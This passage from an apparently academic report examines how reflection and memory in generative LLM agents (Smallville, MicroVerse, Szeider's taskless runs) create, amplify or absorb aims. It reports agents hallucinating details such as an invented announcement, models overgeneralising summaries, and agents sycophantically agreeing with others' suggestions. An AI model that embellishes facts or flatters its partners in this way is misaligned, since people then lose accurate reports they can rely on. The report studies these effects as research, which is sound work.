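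Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, also objects to personalities that drift with the prompt, but has a second complaint: ordinary reflection changes too little. An agent can summarise a lesson, yet it "cannot 'change who it is'", because the summary is only stored text and leaves the agent's underlying dispositions alone. Liu's design therefore represents those dispositions as numbers that a reflection can edit. At any time the agent is in one of several states, such as calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. A table $P_t$, called a transition matrix, contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state. After every action, a language model reviews what happened and which tendency was behind it, and then proposes a correction. The software turns the text of this reflection, $R_t$, into a table of changes $\Delta(R_t)$ and updates the probabilities:

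$$P_{t+1} = \mathrm{Normalize}\big(P_t + \eta\,\Delta(R_t)\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ keeps each change small, and normalising makes every row add up to 1 again. In Liu's sample code, $\eta$ is 0.05 and all transitions start out equally likely, at 0.25 each if there are four states. Suppose an agent concludes that it tends to act rashly when alert, and the software translates this into $-1$ for moving from alert to impulsive and $+1$ for moving from alert to calm. The probability of becoming impulsive drops to 0.20, and that of becoming calm rises to 0.30. Five such reflections in a row would reduce the probability of becoming impulsive to zero.

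Liu's description of the Smallville personas as "hand-authored and fixed" is a little unfair, because Park and colleagues call the initial memories starting points and expect an agent's summary and behaviour to evolve as its experience grows. A reflection can change the text that guides an agent by altering this summary. Liu's design also gives the disposition to the language model as text, since the prompt for each action includes the name of the current state. The main difference is how long a reflection's influence lasts. A reflection in Smallville influences an agent only if the software retrieves it or works it into the summary, whereas an edited probability in Liu's design stays in effect even if the software never retrieves the reflection behind it.

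But an agent's disposition can change without changing its aims. An impulsive Eddy and a calm Eddy could both spend the afternoon composing. For reflection to change what he works towards in Liu's design, the change would have to appear in some other text, most likely the agent's self-model, a short account of who it is. In the sample code, the language model rewrites this account from the twenty latest memories. The self-model is similar to Smallville's summary description, but is made without the three searches. Liu also describes Generative Life Agents, a system in which a reflective process explicitly rewrites an agent's traits, goals and interests. This bears much more directly on aims, because an edit to a list of goals can affect plans without being phrased as a remark about someone's character. It would also make the effects of reflection easier to study, since the list could be compared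 before and after.

Liu tested the basic mechanism in a prototype with no language model. Agents that began with identical dispositions developed distinct, stable personalities when their reflections changed the table of probabilities. Matched controls, whose reflections were only stored as text, did not. Nothing in the prototype could read that text, so it could not affect what the agents did. The comparison supports the claim that editing the table can produce lasting differences, but it doesn't show how much stored sentences can change an agent like Eddy, whose model reads them every morning.

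## What the language model adds when it draws conclusions

If reflections are only summaries, as Feng and colleagues treat them, they shouldn't be able to create new aims. Information theory has an exact version of this argument, which makes it easier to see where the argument fails.

### The data-processing argument

Let $R$ be a reflection, $P$ the agent's persona and $E$ the recorded events. The weights $W$ are the numbers in which the model stores what it learned in training, and they stay fixed during a simulation. $S$ stands for sampling. The model gives each possible next word a probability and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reflections. Together these four things determine the reflection:

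$$R = f(P, E, W, S)$$

Let $X$ be whatever we want to know about the simulated world, such as whether Sam Moore plans to make an announcement tomorrow. The mutual information $I(X;R)$ is the amount by which reading $R$ reduces our uncertainty about $X$. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. According to the data-processing inequality,

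$$I(X;R) \le I(X;P,E)$$

A reflection carries no more information about the simulated world than the persona and the events do together. This is true if the weights and the sampling are independent of $X$ given $P$ and $E$, meaning that they add no information about $X$ once we know the persona and the events. That condition seems to hold, because fixed weights don't vary with what happens in Smallville and a fresh random draw is unrelated to anything that has already happened.

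The proof is short. Someone who has read the persona, the events and the reflection has the information in the first two, plus whatever the reflection adds:

$$I(X;P,E,R) = I(X;P,E) + I(X;R \mid P,E)$$

Under the condition, the last term is zero. Someone who has read only the reflection can't know more than someone who has read everything, so the inequality holds.

The inequality limits how much information a reflection can carry about the world, but it doesn't limit what the reflection can contain. Suppose nothing in an agent's memory bears on Sam's plans. Then $I(X;P,E)$ is zero, so $I(X;R)$ is zero too. The model can still write "Sam is going to make an announcement tomorrow", a definite sentence that carries no information about what Sam will do. Similarly, a model that ended every reflection with "and wants to sail around the world" would satisfy the inequality, because a phrase that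 never varies carries no information about anybody. But it would also give all twenty-five residents of Smallville an unsourced aim.

This kind of content would be a serious defect in a finding about Klaus Mueller, but it matters much less in an aim, because the model can base a plan on a sentence whether or not it was true when the model wrote it. If Klaus's planning prompt includes a wish to sail, the model may well have him look for a boat.

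The condition also fails for anything that happens after the reflection. Suppose Klaus has handed in his paper and nothing in his memory hints at what he will study next. The model writes that he is dedicated to studying prisons or that he is dedicated to studying schools, each with a probability of one half, and his plans follow the sentence. If $X'$ is the topic he works on the following week, then

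$$I(X';P,E) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(X';R) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The reflection now carries more information about Klaus's next week than his whole past does. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the random draw has become one of the causes of $X'$. Aims are about what an agent will do, so the data-processing argument doesn't apply to them.

### What more computation can bring out

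Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, have a different objection to how people use the inequality. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who therefore already knows every consequence of a given set of facts. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and its own practice games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike classical information, epiplexity can increase when a program merely transforms the data.

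Their subject is training data, so the comparison with an agent's memory is only an analogy. But it fits quite well with a case Park and colleagues describe, in which Isabella Rodriguez is asked what she is passionate about these days. If the model summarises all her experiences to fit into the prompt, she gives an uninformative answer about collaborations, projects and keeping the café clean and organised. If the software first selects the relevant memories, she mentions making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party. Both answers draw on the same memory, but the second makes better use of it.

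Reflections can do something similar. A reflection on the interest in research that Klaus shares with Maria Lopez could lead him to ask her to read his draft, even if his planning prompt had no room for the records it was based on. Asking her would be new to his plans and might surprise the designers, but on the scale used here it would be a derived means, because it serves the paper he was already writing. An unsourced aim needs something that the records don't imply.

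### Two embellishments from Smallville

The Smallville model did add things of that kind to its answers. Yuriko Yamamoto said her neighbour Adam Smith was an economist who had "authored Wealth of Nations". The eighteenth-century economist of the same name wrote that book, and the model evidently took the detail from its training. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. This probably also came from the model's training, since candidates for office often make announcements.

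Both were answers to interview questions, not stored reflections. Park and colleagues also found that agents rarely invented things outright. Agents sometimes failed to remember an event, but they didn't claim to have experienced one that had never happened to them. Of 453 answers about whether one agent knew of another, six (1.3%) were hallucinated. However, the researchers could check those answers against the memory stream, and a yes-or-no question leaves much less room for embellishment than a request for high-level insights.

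If the two embellishments had been reflections, they would also have had different effects. Yuriko's might have changed what she talked about with her neighbour. Isabella's could have gone straight into a plan, because the model could have set aside an hour for her to attend the next day's announcement. That would be a one-off errand, and only a more general addition, such as a passion for local politics, would give her something to organise her days around.

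### How summaries widen their sources

Summaries by language models often contain claims that their sources don't support. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, cite earlier work on news summaries that found misrepresentation rates from 15% for GPT models to 34% for Gemini. Their own study examines a subtler error, in which the summary makes a broader claim than the source does about the same topic. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

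Peters and Chin-Yee counted three changes as broadening. A model could drop a quantity, turning a result about some patients into one about patients in general. It could change a finding from the past tense to the present, so that a result from one study reads as a general fact. Or it could turn a description into advice. Across all models, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract. The worst three, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of summaries, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For full medical articles, the odds for the models tested were 4.85 times those for expert-written summaries of the same articles.

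Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion to about 1.9 times those for a plain request, although Claude was again an exception. An instruction to use "only the information above", like the one in Smallville's prompt for questions, may therefore be weaker protection than it looks. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%. This suggests that $S$ in the formula above, and not only the weights, contributes to the broadening.

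Inferring Klaus's dedication from his reading resembles the first two changes combined. The inference can make an aim seem more permanent or important than the records justify, which may strengthen the aim, but its topic stays the same.

Turning a description into advice is the change most similar to creating an aim, because it adds a direction to a statement of fact. For instance, an abstract reported results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain patients, and a summary by Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that the diet should be considered as a preferred approach. Peters and Chin-Yee give separate counts of the three changes only for the four older models. In 800 summaries of abstracts that these models wrote in response to a plain request, the counts were as follows:

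| Change from abstract to summary | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From a limited group to a general category | 148 | 18.5% |
| From description to advice | 19 | 2.4% |
| From advice to description | 30 | 3.8% |

The models removed advice more often than they added it. If reflections behaved like these summaries, they would exaggerate existing aims far more often than create new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the four models and part of the model family used in Smallville, turned description into advice in only 3 of its 200 summaries.

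The comparison probably understates what reflection can add. The models in the study had to summarise, whereas the reflection prompt requires inference. The abstracts were also about drugs, diets and disinformation, and a summary of a drug trial can leave out what people want more easily than a description of a person can. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models do.

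### Summaries of summaries

A single summary that slightly overstates its source does limited harm, but reflections can build on earlier reflections, so a small bias could accumulate. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied this by passing texts down a chain of model calls, each of which received only the previous output. They used six models and twenty starting texts, and ran each chain for fifty steps. They asked the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at every step.

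They wanted to know whether chains that began with very different texts ended up in the same place, which they call an attractor. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain, $y_{50}$, from the value at the start, $y_0$:

$$y_{50} = a + s\,y_0$$

Differences between the starting texts are fully preserved when $s$ is 1 and disappear when $s$ is 0. The strength of the attractor is $1-s$, and its position is $a/(1-s)$, the value that a further chain would leave unchanged. With invented values of $a = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, a text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58 and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.42, so both move toward the attractor at 0.5.

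Perez and colleagues found attractors for every combination of model, task and property. The attractor for toxicity was the strongest, and chains quickly settled near zero toxicity whatever the first text was like. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly used chains of translations, also found that distortion builds up over repeated steps. Lower temperatures and more restrictive prompts reduced the distortion but didn't prevent it.

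A request for high-level insights gives the model more freedom than a request to rephrase, so a chain of reflections should drift fairly strongly towards whatever the model tends to write. These experiments did not measure aims, but "passionate" and "dedicated" seem likely enough endpoints for descriptions of a student, and Klaus's reflections do end by describing him as highly dedicated. If so, agents with different personas would gradually become more alike. Two features of Smallville work against this. Agents constantly add new observations to memory, which does not happen in a telephone chain, and a two-day simulation allows only a few levels of reflection, compared with the chain's fifty steps.

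Drift can also make a preference stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite of the memory changes this to liking spicy food, and another changes it to loving very spicy food, until the agent suggests wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli. In this report's terms, the aim has been strengthened without any new event. The example is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

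*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better measurements. Its agents solve tasks while a model turns the records of past attempts into general lessons for later use. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 solved nineteen abstract visual puzzles without memory. The researchers then had it write and repeatedly update lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. With these lessons in its prompt, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 54%. When the model instead derived its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the solutions themselves did not cause the drop.

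To find out which part of the updating did the damage, Zhang and colleagues processed the same records in the same order but varied what the model could see and change:

| What the model does with each new record | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites the existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
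| Adds lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Smallville most resembles the 50% condition, because the software never edits old reflections but the model can read them when it writes new ones. Hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy by 20 points, which is good evidence that a model's earlier conclusions distort its later ones even when the underlying records are sound. The effect may be smaller in Smallville, since its prompts can mix reflections with the original observations. Zhang and colleagues could tell that the lessons had got worse by checking against the puzzles' correct answers, but there is no correct answer to what Klaus should care about. The experiment also can't show which way his aims would drift.

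A new aim might arise through repeated abstraction, which Zhang and colleagues found removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated science laboratory with fifteen tasks, they compared lessons drawn from one task at a time with lessons drawn from all the tasks so far. The combined memory collected overgeneralised entries at about five times the rate, as rated by a language model. Klaus's reflections lose detail in a similar way as they become more abstract, so a temporary task could become a lasting aim if its deadline were dropped, without the model inventing anything.

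### Errors that produce their own evidence

A faulty entry can affect an agent's behaviour for as long as it stays in memory. Zhang and colleagues found a stored routine that led an agent on a simulated shopping site to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something. When they deleted that one entry, the agent's success rate rose.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls the central risk of reflective memory "self-reinforcing error". If an agent wrongly concludes that some software always fails with a certain setting, it avoids the setting and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Du points out that the danger grows with the agent's lifetime, because one wrong conclusion may influence thousands of later decisions.

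Storing the conclusion separately makes this worse. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a stored reflection as an independent memory entry, detached from the details of the events behind it. The paper presents this as an advantage because it filters out noise, but those details may include reasons to doubt the conclusion. The paper also distinguishes reflection that relies on the model's own knowledge from reflection that uses feedback from the environment. Reflection in Smallville mostly relies on the model's own knowledge. Nothing in the town would contradict a sentence about Klaus's dedication in the way that an error message shows that a program doesn't run.

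A mistaken conclusion about an agent's aims can become true if the agent acts on it. If the model wrongly concludes that Klaus loves research and his plans follow that conclusion, a fair observer would agree with it after a few weeks. In Du's example, by contrast, the agent's belief about the software remains false however long it avoids the setting.

The usual remedy is to require evidence. Du describes a rule that requires an agent to cite, for example, three specific failures when it calls a piece of software unreliable. This should discourage baseless conclusions and gives human reviewers something to check, but Du notes that the cited failures may not be typical. Smallville already has a version of this rule, since the model cites numbered statements for each insight.

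Citations work less well for aims than for facts, however. Suppose the model concludes that Klaus wants a research career and cites a record of him spending hours on his paper. The record is genuine, and it does show that he spends hours on research. To see how much it shows about his ambitions, we can put in some invented numbers. Say one student in five wants a research career. With a deadline that week, 90% of those students would put in the hours, and so would 80% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Klaus wants the career, given the hours, is

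$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.22$$

The record raises the probability that Klaus wants a research career from 20% to 22%. Four such records would raise it to 29% if they were independent, but they aren't, because they all concern the same paper and deadline. A single record of Klaus asking a professor about doctoral programmes would raise it much more. If half of the students who want a research career would ask, and only 5% of the others, that record would raise the probability from 20% to 71%.

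Counting citations is therefore a poor test of a conclusion about an aim. A better test is whether the cited records would be surprising if the agent did not have the aim. The model could also have to cite the strongest evidence against each conclusion, which the Smallville prompt doesn't require. If Klaus had told Ayesha Khan that he couldn't wait to be done with the paper, that remark should count for more than a record of another afternoon in the library.

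As a further safeguard, Lam and colleagues propose regularly comparing the memory with a log of raw observations that nobody can alter. If each round of summarising adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total after $T$ rounds can reach $T\varepsilon$. If the software corrects the memory every $N$ rounds, the total stays at around $N\varepsilon$ or below, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With three rounds of reflection a day and an invented $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the limit after thirty days is 0.90 without corrections and about 0.03 with daily corrections. Lam and colleagues concede that a strict check may also reject legitimate changes.

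Smallville's memory stream could serve as such a log, because it keeps the original observations. But for aims, the result would depend heavily on when the software ran the check. If the model gave Klaus an unsourced wish to sail and the software checked it that evening, it would find no support for the wish and could delete it. A month later, the log might contain a dozen sailing lessons and several conversations about boats, and the wish would pass the same check. To detect that the model had made up the wish, the software would have to use only observations recorded before the reflection.

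## Interests taken over from other agents

When two residents of Smallville talk, each stores records of the other's projects in memory. Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents at the start and end of the two-day simulation, and the share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The average agent went from knowing four others to knowing almost eighteen. An agent whose persona covers one job and a few neighbours can soon have records about art, Shakespeare and an election campaign in its memory. In two cases, an agent later presented such material as an interest of its own.

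### Isabella Rodriguez and English literature

Other agents suggested ideas for Isabella's Valentine's Day party, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. According to Park and colleagues, these ideas didn't fit her interests and characteristics, but she rarely said no. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she answered that she was "very interested in literature" and had also been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. Park and colleagues concluded that other agents' interests had shaped hers over time.

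Park and colleagues don't say who suggested the reading. Ayesha Khan is the obvious candidate, because she is writing her senior thesis on the language of Shakespeare's plays. If it was Ayesha, the interest probably began in her persona and reached Isabella through a conversation, which the software stored as an observation. The model may then have written a reflection about Isabella's love of literature, but it could also have based her answer on the conversation itself, which a question about literature could retrieve.

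By either route, this is an adopted interest, since it came from recorded events. It is harder to call it an aim, because even if Isabella had put on the reading, the reading would have served the party and so been a derived means. Literature would be one of her aims if she kept making time for it after the party, but Park and colleagues don't report that she did.

The interview question was also leading. A model that tends to agree with people might have Isabella claim an interest in anything she is asked about. Asking her the same question before the simulation would have been a useful control, as would asking her afterwards about a subject nobody in town had mentioned, such as marine biology. If she claimed to be very interested in that too, her original answer would be weak evidence that Ayesha had influenced her.

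### What inspires Klaus Mueller

Klaus's interview is better evidence because the question named no topic. Asked what inspired him most in life, he mentioned his research projects and creative writing, then "the intersection of local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature". He was also fascinated by Abigail's art project and by Jennifer Moore's passion for art and community involvement. Most of this resembles the concerns of other residents:

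| What Klaus named | Likely source | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Ayesha Khan | Klaus praises her ideas for creative writing workshops |
| Local politics | Sam Moore's campaign | Klaus has heard that Sam may run for mayor |
| Medication development | John Lin | John's persona is about making medication easier to get |
| Mathematical patterns in nature | Perhaps Wolfgang Schulz | Maria Lopez says that Wolfgang likes mathematical music composition |
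| An art project | Abigail Chen | Klaus names Abigail, who is an animator |
| Art and community involvement | Jennifer Moore | Klaus names her |

The matches for medication and mathematics are weak. John sells medication but doesn't develop it, and Park and colleagues print no conversation between him and Klaus. They also describe no mathematician, though they introduce only some of the twenty-five agents, so there may be a better match among the rest. The model probably added the "intersection" of the three subjects itself. No agent in the published excerpts works on anything like it, and the phrase reads as if the model had joined several unrelated records into one sentence.

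Klaus also connects the new material to his old subject, saying that the art interests him especially for how it relates to gentrification. When the interviewers asked him what his interest was, he mentioned writing, research, gentrification and different points of view, but not medication or mathematics. The two questions may have retrieved different memories. If so, the wider interests were available to the model when a question retrieved them, but they hadn't become a settled part of how Klaus described himself.

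### Plans for the evening

In the same set of interviews, Klaus's stated plans had not widened along with his professed interests. Asked what he would be doing at five times of day, he said that at six in the evening he would be at the library working on his research paper, and that at ten he would probably be studying for it. The other three answers were about getting up and having lunch. His account of a typical weekday also centers on the library and the paper.

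One plan did come out of his conversations. Klaus and Ayesha had agreed to exchange research tips with Wolfgang over lunch. The plan is a derived means, because it serves the research he was already doing.

The evidence from Klaus's plans is limited, however, because an interest he picked up during the second day came too late for that day's agenda. A plan for a third day would have been a fairer test.

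The party provides a second comparison between what agents say and what they plan. Seven of the twelve invited agents didn't come. Three cited conflicts, among them the painter Rajiv Patel, who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested in attending but had made no plan to go that day. Evidently, an agent can easily express interest in another agent's project without planning to take part. Rajiv, meanwhile, kept to his existing aim despite the invitation.

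### Agreeable by training

Park and colleagues suspect that the agents were too cooperative because of instruction tuning, further training that teaches a language model to follow people's instructions and tends to make it polite. They saw the same politeness in Mei Lin's conversations with her husband, which often opened with a formal greeting and ended with "It was good talking to you as always". They describe these only as possible effects of the tuning. The agents could still disagree at times. Tom Moreno, for example, told Isabella that he didn't like Sam Moore and thought him out of touch with the community.

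If the explanation is right, the important step happens during the conversation, before any reflection. Once the model has Isabella welcome the idea of a Shakespeare reading, her welcome is part of the record. A later reflection that she enjoys literature would fairly summarize what she said. The published results don't show whether reflection caused her answer or Klaus's. To test that, Park and colleagues would have had to rerun the town without reflection and repeat the questions.

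An agreeable model could also make Isabella more like the agents she talks to, or more like the character the model plays by default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the second possibility. It cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. It also cites the view that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. Isabella's remark about creativity and innovation would suit that default character at least as well as a student of Shakespeare.

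*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews another explanation, that the persona at the start of a conversation loses influence as text accumulates after it. This should matter less in Smallville, where the software repeats a summary of the agent in many prompts.

*Lyfe Agents* (2023) reports an experiment that, unlike Isabella's case, included interviews before the simulation. Eight agents with different inclinations to join a social club attended an activity fair, where two of them, Lorenzo and Julian, were keen to found new clubs. In the interviews beforehand, five of the eight gave consistent answers across three runs. Afterwards, many agents were less firm in their choices, which the paper attributes to persuasion by others. Comparing interviews from before and after gives better evidence of influence than a single interview at the end.

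Even before the fair, Lorenzo often wanted to join a "Sakuramachi club" instead of the anime club he was supposed to lead. The idea apparently came from other cultural interests in his backstory. Without the first interview, the researchers could easily have mistaken it for an interest he picked up at the fair.

### An election in Riverbend

Platnick and colleagues, who regard such changes as a fault, measured how well agents keep their personas during a mayoral election in the fictional town of Riverbend. The candidates are Alice, a conservative urban planner who values historical preservation, and Bob, a progressive urban planner who wants rapid modernisation. Charlie spreads disinformation about Alice, and Dorothy and Ellen are voters. Each simulation covers seven hours of election day. Platnick and colleagues ran three versions of the candidates four times each, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini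 and Qwen2.5-7B.

In the baseline version, which follows the Smallville design, the model infers who Bob is from his general memory every hour. The ID-RAG version stores his persona separately as a small network of facts, such as that he values modernisation, and adds the ones relevant to the situation to his prompt. A third version always adds all the facts.

Every hour, the candidates answered twenty questions about themselves. A program turned each answer and the corresponding correct answer into embeddings, $a_i$ and $c_i$, and averaged their similarity:

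$$\mathit{recall} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\cos(a_i, c_i)$$

Baseline scores were around 0.56 for GPT-4o, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the two GPT models' scores fell over the day. With GPT-4o mini, ID-RAG raised the seventh-hour score from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob.

Platnick and colleagues attribute the low baseline scores to dilution, meaning that new experiences crowd the persona out of the prompt. The remedy gives this some support, because it changes only how the persona gets into the prompt, while the memory keeps growing as before. If that improves recall, at least part of the problem is that the persona was missing from the prompt, and reflection need not have written anything new. But a separate store would help whether observations, conversations or reflections crowded out the persona, so the result can't show which of them did.

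The quiz also favours ID-RAG, because the correct answers came from the same facts that the software could look up for the agents during the quiz.

Bob can score low without having taken up Alice's views, because the questions include facts such as how many years he has worked in his profession, which he could forget without changing his politics. In the sample self-description that Platnick and colleagues print, baseline Bob is still a progressive urban planner who is "deeply committed to progress and innovation" and is refining his campaign. They could measure adoption by scoring Bob's answers against the correct answers for Alice as well as those for Bob. If his similarity to Alice rose over the day while his similarity to his own persona fell, she would be a plausible source of the change.

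### Drift that was there from the start

A much larger experiment suggests that apparent drift is often a model's failure to take on its assigned persona in the first place. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,238 agents on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They placed each agent on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (roughly, a concern with security) to self-expression. The agents held 3,895 conversations on topics such as the retirement age and farmers' use of water. After each conversation, the software stored a summary for each agent that included an estimate of how the conversation had affected the agent's values.

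Another language model then judged which values the agents expressed. By the stricter of two standards, the results were as follows:

| Model | Agents that expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | Agents whose values drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

More than half of the agents failed at the start, and few changed afterwards, although their memories explicitly recorded how each conversation might have affected them. Isabella may likewise have been ready on her first morning to say she loved literature.

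The drift figures are probably somewhat low because Atif and colleagues compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, and the average agent had only about six conversations. Broad values may also be harder to change than a specific interest, such as a taste for Shakespeare.

The share of agents with both traditional and survival values was 10.3% by assignment, but the judge put the final share at 18.4% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. Since Atif and colleagues paired agents at random across cultures, a shift in the same direction in all three models looks more like a tendency of the models than the influence of particular partners.

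*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found even less influence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. What agents posted changed very little over time, and the most active agents changed least. The paper calls this "interaction without influence" and suggests that how an agent develops depends on its underlying model or initial prompt. It examined agents' posts, whereas the Smallville interviews asked agents about themselves, and it is easier to get an agent to give an agreeable answer in an interview than to post about a new subject.

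### Rewriting a profile during reflection

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of reflection more directly. Its twenty-five agents, which run on Claude Haiku 4.5, compete for water in a desert. Each has a fixed original profile and an editable copy that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The model can edit the copy only during reflection, which begins when a threshold is reached, as in Smallville. In runs of forty time steps, five agents revised their profiles with a threshold of 40, two with 80 and one with 150, the threshold used in Smallville.

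More reflection brought more revisions, as expected, since agents can revise themselves only when they reflect. Each threshold had only one run, so the exact numbers mean little. In nine earlier runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". In the threshold runs, characters designed to be ruthless gained a few boundaries that protect others.

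These additions restrict how an agent may act and seldom give it something to pursue. Ng and colleagues can't say whether the additions come from the model's training, the harsh setting or the reflection prompt. The prompt shows the two profiles side by side, which may suggest that a change is due. The researchers plan to test whether agents pick up such changes from each other. They also warn that a revised profile doesn't show that an agent acts differently. In one run, a self-interested character called Hale revised its identity five times without completing a trade.

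## Agents that start without a persona or a task

Klaus Mueller's dedication to research is hard to credit to a reflection, because his designers probably wrote the research into his persona. An agent without a persona avoids this problem. If it settles on a project and keeps at it, the project must have come from its prompt, from something that happened to it, or from the model. Several researchers have built agents like this, usually to find out what language models do when nobody gives them a task.

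### Eighteen runs with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could think, read from and write to a memory that lasted the whole run, and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It ended the cycle by writing a private note with a reflection on its work and a plan, and this note opened the next cycle. The model also received its full history of messages and thoughts each time, whereas Smallville's retrieval step can leave an idea out of the next prompt.

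Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In systematic production, the agent gives itself a project and works on it over several cycles. In methodological self-inquiry, it forms hypotheses about how it works and tests them. In recursive conceptualisation, it develops philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Systematic production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
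| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The pattern clearly depends on the model. All six runs with the OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, were among the seven productive ones. If the patterns had nothing to do with the model, the probability of this would be

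$$\binom{7}{6} \Big/ \binom{18}{6} = \frac{7}{18{,}564} \approx 0.0004$$

That figure makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs and I chose the two OpenAI models after seeing the table. But it would take a lot of after-the-fact selection to get a result this lopsided by chance.

### From ant colonies to an algorithm

O3-B, the second of the three o3 runs, is the best documented case of a lasting project. The agent's first objective was to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". It then chose to study ant colonies. Ants leave a scent called pheromone on the paths they use, and other ants prefer the paths that smell strongest. Because the scent evaporates, poor routes fade. Ant colony optimisation is a family of algorithms that copy this behaviour to find good routes through a network.

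While O3-B was analysing how such algorithms fail, it proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad paths. Its formula divides the attraction of a path by

$$1 + \tau_n^{\gamma}$$

where $\tau_n$ is the amount of negative pheromone and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it repels. If $\gamma$ is 2, a path with no negative pheromone keeps its full attraction, and a path with 3 units keeps only a tenth of it. O3-B turned the idea into pseudocode for what it called signed-pheromone ant colony optimisation.

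O3-B spent the remaining cycles on this algorithm. It analysed a small model with two paths to find out when the algorithm settles and when it oscillates. It also connected negative pheromone to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, and concluded that the pheromone could act as a soft shield against dangerous actions. To test this, it designed an experiment in a simulated grid and wrote the program. It couldn't run code, so in the last cycle it traced the program by hand, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

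If we let the prompt take the place of the persona, the steps can be graded like this:

| Cycles | What O3-B took up | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building a knowledge base through exploration | Restated aim |
| 1–2 | Understanding ant colonies | Specified aim |
| 3–5 | Inventing an algorithm with negative pheromone | Specified aim, or perhaps unsourced |
| 6–10 | Analysing, testing and debugging the algorithm | Derived means |

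O3-B worked on the algorithm for most of the run, which is much better evidence of an aim than Eddy Lin's single afternoon of composing. It is harder to say whether the aim was new, because almost any later project can count as a more specific form of the wish to explore. But the prompt told the agent to find something to explore without mentioning ants or negative pheromone, and the o3 agents sent the operator less than one message per run on average, so the model very probably supplied everything specific about the project.

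Long reflections don't seem to have been necessary. Over ten cycles, the o3 agents wrote an average of only about 500 characters of structured reflection and planning, compared with 35,800 for Claude Sonnet 4. The o3 agents also wrote about 19,300 characters to memory, so O3-B's project probably survived mainly through its working notes and message history. However, 500 characters is still enough to record several important decisions.

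### Exploration in the prompt

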